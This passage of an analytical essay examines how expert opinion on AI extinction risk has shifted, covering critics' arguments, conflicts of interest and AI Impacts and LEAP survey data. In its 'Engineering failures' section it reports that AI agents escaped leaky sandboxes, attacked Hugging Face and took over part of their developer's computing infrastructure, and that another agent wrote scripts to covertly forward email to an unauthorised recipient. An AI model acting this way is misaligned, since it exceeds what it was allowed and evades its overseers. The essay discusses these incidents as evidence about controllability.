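Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whom Bengio once supervised, helped develop the machine translation methods that led to the design behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Cho told VentureBeat that he had immense respect for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun but disliked seeing the press revive the idea of the "hero scientist". He said that thousands of people had built machine learning together, and that the organisers of open letters deliberately put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He also thought that estimates of what will happen and how bad it would be were always partly subjective.

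Cho applied this to himself. He said his own authority was "not well-calibrated" and that he didn't tell people how he saw AI risk, though he did reject both the idea that AI will kill everyone and the idea that it will cure everything. His argument is a good reason to give less weight to any one scientist's opinion, but it applies to LeCun as much as to Hinton. Someone who ignores both should return to the estimate she had before hearing from either, not a lower one.

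He also complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He noted that Altman had no proposal at a Senate hearing for regulating existing military uses of AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues had made a broader version of this complaint in their reply to the pause letter that March. They wanted regulators to concentrate on what companies were already doing. *Existential Risk?* cites Bender's list of real harms, which includes discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Bender made the case again in 2025 in *The AI Con*, a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

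Their argument is strong because these harms have identifiable victims and regulators have limited time. But it concerns what deserves attention, and has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can agree with Bender's whole list without changing that estimate.

Whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms is an empirical question. In the Swedish opinion pages described earlier, articles about immediate risks outnumbered those about long-term ones by almost three to one, so extinction had hardly crowded them out there. Some measures can also address both kinds of risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* backs proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with present harms, to make developers legally liable and to let people override an AI's decisions. Bengio spent years working on present harms before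 he turned to extinction, and he told Obsolete that the choice between the two was false. Regulators' time is limited even when both sides agree on proposals, however, so Gebru and Bender could still be right about priorities.

### A letter from the other side

Cho thought it would be ridiculous to write a letter denying that a rogue AI would turn everyone into paperclips. BCS, the professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, published a similar letter in July 2023. The signatories declared that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right".

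The condition makes the letter hard to interpret. If it applies only to the second half of the sentence, the signatories denied the danger outright. If it applies to the whole sentence, they said AI will be safe if people make the right decisions, which Bengio could agree with.

More than 1,370 people signed, nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its release. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* calls them all experts, but they included the head of a think tank and people from health and industry. BCS's *The future of AI*, its selected list of signatories, includes AI specialists such as Max Bramer, who chaired BCS's AI group. The count is therefore as weak a guide to the views of AI researchers in general as the count on the extinction statement.

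The organisers also had an interest in the remedy they proposed. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI, and his organisation awards professional qualifications. Ng, by contrast, called proposals to license AI itself "massively, colossally dumb". The sceptics, like the converts, disagree among themselves about policy.

### Who profits from the warnings?

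Ng has accused companies of stirring up fear to get publicity, impress investors, and persuade governments to restrict the free models that compete with theirs. The last is called regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He had already told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Mitchell also told The Hub that calling your AI powerful enough to destroy humanity is great marketing.

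LeCun calls warnings like Altman's and Amodei's "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, Altman and Amodei are speaking against their own interest, which makes their warnings stronger evidence, at least of sincerity. LeCun explains Amodei's warnings by calling him "deluded".

The worried side also has interests that don't come from sales. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, said in 2023 that it got over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. LeCun blames that philosophical movement for much of the alarm, and points out that a co-founder of the foundation is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister.

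A motive can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence. An observer who learns that Altman would have signed regardless of what he believed should reverse whatever increase his signature made to her estimate of AI risk. Lowering the estimate further would treat his conflict of interest as evidence that AI is safe.

The sceptics have interests too. Ng co-founded Coursera and founded DeepLearning.AI, which both teach people to use AI. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing models that outsiders could download, and strict licensing would have made that harder. He has since left Meta without changing his mind, so loyalty to his employer probably wasn't the main reason for his opinion. But his opinion still fits his interests, because he now runs a start-up, AMI Labs, and worries that large companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from newcomers (El Destape's *Está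 delirando*).

People with money in AI disagree with each other, which makes the charge harder to test. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei wanted a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown, Asianet Newsable reported. All four profit from AI, so that motive can't explain why any of them holds one view rather than the other.

Serious researchers remain on both sides of the dispute even when everybody with a product to sell is excluded. More than 100 professors of AI, including Russell, signed the extinction statement. Hinton answered Ng in a tweet that his departure from Google didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by large companies (SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023)). He is right, although one scientist's departure can't show what the companies were doing. Mitchell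 and Bender, who hold academic posts and have no AI company to protect, reject the warnings. The motive argument therefore helps little except in discounting executives.

### "Engineering failures"

A Russian article on the October 2026 letter, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*, also reports LeCun's description of the recent break-outs as engineering failures, but doesn't say where he made it. He had made much the same argument at greater length in an interview with Forlini, which she published on 1 October. He told her that the incidents were "totally preventable" because "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do".

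The first part is hard to dispute, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity test. If LeCun means that the agents pursued their assigned task in a way nobody wanted, he is describing the problem that worries Bengio and Russell.

Poor sandboxes also weaken the case he made in 2023, which depended on developers keeping early systems isolated. He said then that dangerous AI would not come about "by default, just because we are careless". He now says that AI companies don't understand cybersecurity and that paranoia leads some of their staff to make bad decisions, so he has less reason to trust them to build AI safely.

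Russell described the same events as "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The same event can be both a leaky sandbox and a loss of control, so LeCun and Russell differ mostly about what to expect next. If the sandboxes were the whole problem, better sandboxes should prevent more such events.

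An early test counts slightly against LeCun. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected this was a side effect of training its models to resist hidden instructions from attackers, but wasn't sure. A stronger sandbox might have blocked the emails if the scripts had run, but it wouldn't explain why the agent wrote them.

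Suppose the break-outs had a 60% chance of happening if advanced AI will be hard to control and a 40% chance if it won't, since careless companies have accidents in either case. The break-outs would then be 1.5 times as likely if AI will be hard to control, which would raise a 5% estimate of that possibility to about 7%. LeCun is right not to conclude from the Hugging Face incident that AI will cause extinction, but "zero concerns" goes too far in the other direction.

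### Two laureates against one

LeCun has compared fears of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult" (TIME, *Yann LeCun*), language that suggests he disagrees with the other two laureates about everything. Bengio thinks people exaggerate the split, and that he and LeCun differ on the timeframe of the risk (GZERO Media). LeCun partly agreed in 2023, when he told The Hub that Hinton had become worried after shortening his timeline.

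In the same interview he called language models "intrinsically unsafe". He wasn't worried, because he expected developers to abandon them before they reached human level, and he had an idea for a safer design that nobody had yet built. So his reassurance depends partly on current methods not leading to human-level intelligence, which is a separate question from how dangerous AI would be.

Estimates of the overall risk depend heavily on how likely people think it is that Hinton and Bengio are right that current methods may go most of the way to human-level AI. Suppose two people both see a 25% chance of disaster if language models lead to human-level AI, and a 5% chance if it takes a new and more controllable design. If the first gives Hinton and Bengio's premise an 80% chance of being right and the second gives it 10%, the first should put the overall risk at 21% and the second at 7%. The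 second could look like a sceptic beside the first, even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

LeCun's own figure is far below 7%, because he also trusts developers to avoid dangerous designs and doesn't believe that a capable system will seek control. People who doubt language models can still worry about AI. Gary Marcus has criticised the models for years, yet Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, demands that companies withdraw their agents like cars with defective brakes, because he thinks their unreliability makes them dangerous.

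Two of the three laureates are alarmed and one is not, but their views can't be counted as equal votes because they addressed different questions. LeCun's dissent is most informative about where current methods lead, since all three know a great deal about that. Outsiders have also learned more about this question since 2023 than about the others. AI agents can now sustain a cyberattack, which fits Hinton and Bengio's expectations better than LeCun's. His dissent on this question should therefore count for somewhat less than it did when he made it, although nobody has yet built the human-level AI that would settle it.

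None of the three laureates has a track record on whether people could control such an AI, and they disagree about it even though all three have mastered deep learning. That is a reason to keep the likelihood ratio for any one laureate's opinion on control close to 1, whether he is worried or not.

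## Did the opinion of AI researchers as a whole move too?

The best evidence on what AI researchers as a whole think comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The field has tens of thousands of researchers, and their views can't be inferred from three laureates or from a list of people who chose to sign something.

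The second and third surveys fall on either side of the conversions. Grace's team ran the second between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and the third in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. The team ran the fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes it in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

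| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | – | – | 15% | 10% |
| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10% to extinction or similar | – | – | 41–51%, depending on wording | 51%, wordings combined |
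| Gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes | – | 48% | 38% | – |

High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Extinction or similar" includes a permanent and severe loss of human power, so these figures are higher than they would be for extinction alone.

The surveys avoid some of the problems with open letters. Grace's team chose whom to invite, so it knows how many people didn't answer. In 2023 it described the survey only vaguely in the invitations, to avoid especially attracting people with strong opinions about AI risk. It also offered $50 for taking part, after a pilot showed that the money raised the response rate. Bengio and Dan Hendrycks are among the participants who agreed to be named, but two people can't noticeably change a median of more than a thousand answers.

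### Timelines shortened sharply

AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year in the six years between the first two surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. Researchers as a whole therefore shortened their timelines over the same period as Hinton and Bengio.

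The date is calculated, not asked for directly. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as the chance of reaching the goal within 10, 20 and 40 years. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The forecast depends heavily on how the team asks for those points. In 2023, half of the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's answers put an even chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. This gap is larger than the 13-year change between surveys. But every survey combined both versions, and even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. So the change between surveys looks real, although the level of the forecast is very uncertain.

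The same goes for another pair of questions, one about tasks and one about occupations. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet respondents in 2024 didn't expect it to be possible to automate all occupations until 2098, 56 years after high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in the earlier surveys and don't know what causes it. Respondents can't have a firm view of the date if asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes their answer by half a century. But the estimate for occupations also moved earlier with each survey, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

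Respondents changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 of them, such as folding laundry. The expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Many of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, people who had carefully worked out how much faster AI was advancing would probably have revised their forecasts for more of the tasks. Part of the 13-year shift may reflect a new general impression of AI, which is how Hinton described his own change of mind.

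Changes in who took part probably don't explain the shift. The first two surveys covered only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and the third added three more conferences and a journal. Where Grace's team checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the other respondents.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI researchers may expect faster progress than outsiders would, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* makes that less of a worry. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked both groups when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The experts' median answer was 2030, while superforecasters, who have excellent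 forecasting records but not necessarily any background in AI, gave a median of 2028.

### The risk figures barely moved

Between 2022 and 2023, the median chance that surveyed AI researchers gave to extinction or a similar outcome stayed at 5%. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, which is too small a change to show that opinion moved. But only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a true rise of up to about four points.

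Many more respondents answered another question, and their answers suggest the opposite. The survey asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The share who gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability given to those outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Respondents also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes, so they had moved away from both extremes. Whatever the cause, we wouldn't expect this if the field were becoming alarmed along with Hinton and Bengio.

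In 2024 the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this because most people answer such questions with round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and nearly everybody else says 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The mean rose by only about two points, which is close to what chance could produce when individual answers vary so widely.

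The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is more informative, but it can be compared only roughly. Portfolio's figure of 51% combines three versions of the question, while Grace and colleagues reported a range of 41% to 51% across three versions in 2023. The top of that range must come from the version with a median of 10%, because the other two had medians of 5%, which means that no more than half of their respondents gave 10% or higher. One of those two produced the 41%, and the other lay somewhere between 41% and 50%. Weighted by how many people answered each version, the combined share in 2023 was between 44% and 48%.

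The rise to 51% was therefore about three to seven points, if the 2024 survey used the same versions in similar proportions. Chance alone could produce a difference of about three points. Concern most likely grew slightly between late 2023 and late 2024.

Even this depends on who replied. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and worried researchers may be more willing to answer. Suppose 40% of the people invited in 2024 really saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 13% of them replied, compared with 8.3% of everyone else. The overall response rate would have been about 10%, and the survey would still have found 51%. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found none large enough to affect the results much, but they could only check characteristics they knew about.

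### How much depends on the wording

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the risk question was 5% when it was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar, and 10% when it was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The second version should get lower answers because it is narrower. It leaves out, for example, someone deliberately using an obedient AI to kill everyone.

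Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong apparently made disaster seem more likely, and it changed the median by as much as the whole move from 2023 to 2024. Anyone who compares figures from different surveys without checking the wording could easily mistake a difference in wording for a change of opinion.

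The way a question is asked can matter far more among people who know less about the subject. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower numbers, and this may be because reading the odds of a very rare accident made them realise that 1% is a large number.

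AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method reports that four versions of the risk question in 2023 gave medians of 5% or 10%. This shows the answers are fairly stable when the questions are similar, but all four versions asked for a probability without listing other rare events for comparison. Researchers might give very different answers if they saw such a list first.

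News reports often left out important details. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question also covered a permanent loss of power that people might survive. The 5% figure was a median, and responses varied widely. In one version of the question, the middle half of responses spanned 19 percentage points.

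Other answers in the 2023 survey make the field look less worried. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Hinton's argument that AI could cause extinction relies heavily on that trait. But a chance below even is still far from a dismissal, and there was no consensus on how likely the trait was.

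### Who changed their minds?

The surveys measured the field's opinion at four points in time, but they can't show which researchers changed their minds. If 20 out of 100 researchers raise their estimate from 1% to 20% and another 20 lower theirs from 20% to 1%, the median, the mean and the share above 10% all stay the same, although 40 people have changed their minds. The figures for 2022 and 2023 could therefore have stayed flat despite many conversions like Bengio's, provided that about as many people became less worried.

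The figures can also move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 450 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If 300 newcomers join the field and 210 of them also put it that high, the share rises from 45% to 51%, which is about the size of the change between 2023 and 2024. Many people were entering AI research in those years, and someone who started a doctorate after ChatGPT came out may have chosen the subject because powerful AI seemed near.

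In 2023, participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the subject may make people worried, as it did for Bengio, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with cross-sectional surveys and would need to follow the same people over time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same group repeatedly. In its 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That seems easier than doing every task, yet the experts' date is eight years later than the one from AI Impacts. LEAP asked different people a different question, so the two dates don't show that experts' timelines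 became longer after 2024.

LEAP also had trouble with wording. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's report first presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. LEAP had asked panel members what share of their fellow members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. A member could answer 23% without giving the scenario a 23% chance of happening, if she was certain that the world would be hard to classify and that about a quarter of her colleagues would choose "rapid". The institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

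A panel is useful here only if its organisers publish how individual members' views changed. If LEAP published only a new median each year, it would avoid the problem of newcomers, but readers still couldn't tell whether few members had changed their minds or many had done so in opposite directions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the same people twice, but only before and after an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had slightly changed the wording, and AI had improved since 2023, but most of the gap probably came from who chose to attend. A survey that drew even a small part of its sample from such an audience would greatly exaggerate the field's concern.

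### Other polls of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can give a danger a substantial probability without considering it their main worry. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers described by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when asked to answer in their own words. This is compatible with half of the AI Impacts respondents giving a probability of at least 10%. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. In 2024, 83% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

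The Pew Research Center's 2025 US survey also found AI experts to be fairly hopeful. Portfolio reports that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. This result makes it unlikely that most experts had come to see AI mainly as a threat, although a question about the next twenty years in one country doesn't measure extinction risk.

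People who specialise in AI's harms gave more alarming figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was a Delphi study, in which experts normally answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's opinions before revising their own. The 272 participants estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the figure can't be compared with a 10% chance of extinction or similar.

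The participants also weren't a cross-section of AI researchers. The organisers defined experts as people who know about identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI, and included policy advisers and governance specialists. Surveying this group is a sensible way to find out which harms specialists consider most serious, but it tends to leave out people who think AI is mostly harmless, because they rarely specialise in its harms. Of the 826 invitees whose replies the organisers tracked, 20% completed the survey.

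Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because these companies now publish less at the venues where Grace's team finds its names. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to try to show what such people think. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and overrepresented safety teams. It had released 12 of its 22 interviews when Smartmania wrote about them. Half of the survey respondents gave at least 10% to a somewhat broader outcome, so Nanda's estimate is less unusual than it may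 seem from the video.

Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. The results, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, include:

- 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years.
- 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough to reach it.
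- 30% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible.
- 49% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29% a bad one.
- Almost 40% wanted to slow down the development of the most advanced systems.

With a random sample of 103 people, chance can shift a figure near 50% by about ten points in either direction. The 22% who believed that artificial general intelligence already existed were 23 people. It is also unclear how Cybernews recruited its sample, and people could qualify by contributing to a single preprint, a paper not yet peer-reviewed. The poll therefore can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024, especially because it used different questions and a weaker definition of human-level AI.

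The headline also depends on which answers a reporter adds together. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If this was the Cybernews poll, both reports could be accurate, because Sandle's figure includes people who want to stop development altogether.

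A better question about pace comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers what speed of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose a slower speed and 38% a faster one. In 2024, 34% chose slower and 34% faster. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so a small group may have become considerably more worried while the rest of the field hardly changed its views.

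### Did Hinton and Bengio lead the field or follow it?

Other AI researchers also shortened their timelines, but by less than Hinton and Bengio did. Bengio's new range for human-level AI ended in 2043, while researchers surveyed that autumn gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. By late 2024, the survey date had moved to 2042. The surveys are too far apart to show whether Hinton and Bengio changed their views before their colleagues in the winter of 2022–23. Perhaps neither group led the other, since everyone could try the same chatbot in the same week.

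Hinton and Bengio mostly followed their field on risk. Nearly half of the respondents to the 2022 survey already gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, when both men were still ignoring the existential threat. Hinton's later estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction is close to the surveys' average for extinction or a similar outcome. His estimate is ordinary for the more worried half of his field, although he is often presented as an alarming exception.

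If the two men had quickly persuaded many of their colleagues, the risk figures should have risen by October 2023, by which time most AI researchers would have heard that Hinton had left Google. The figures stayed flat or fell. The small rise by December 2024 could reflect a slower influence, but AI also improved a great deal in those fourteen months, and the surveys don't separate the effect of Hinton's interviews from the effect of better models.

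The risk questions may also miss some of what changed. Except for one version that specifies the next 100 years, they set no time limit on extinction, so a researcher who now expects the danger in 2040 instead of 2060 would give the same answer as before. In 2022, the typical figures were an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 and a 5% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe can only come from such machines and comes soon after them, that is roughly a 2.5% risk by 2060. The figures from late 2024 imply about 5% by 2042, which is twice the risk in half the time. This comparison is rough because it mixes averages from different groups of people, but it suggests that researchers in general, like Hinton, may now see the same danger as closer without having learned much about how to control it.

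Unlike most researchers, Hinton and Bengio came to consider the danger important enough to make it the main subject of their public work. The share of survey respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose only slightly, from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2024.

AI Impacts could use its existing data to see how individual researchers' answers changed, if it can still match the responses of people who took part more than once. Someone who regularly publishes at NeurIPS could have received several of its survey invitations. But it gave each question to only some of the respondents. About 20% of them answered the general risk question in 2022 and 48% in 2023, so a person who took both surveys had roughly a 10% chance of answering it both times. If 200 people took both, only about 19 would have answered it twice.

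A new study could ask several hundred researchers the same dated risk question every year, publish how each anonymous member's answer changed, and ask those who had changed their minds what persuaded them. LEAP is well placed to do this. In the spring of 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That was a few months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If LEAP asks the same people again, it can show how many changed their answers in response to the incident, and whether those who were unworried in the spring changed theirs at all.
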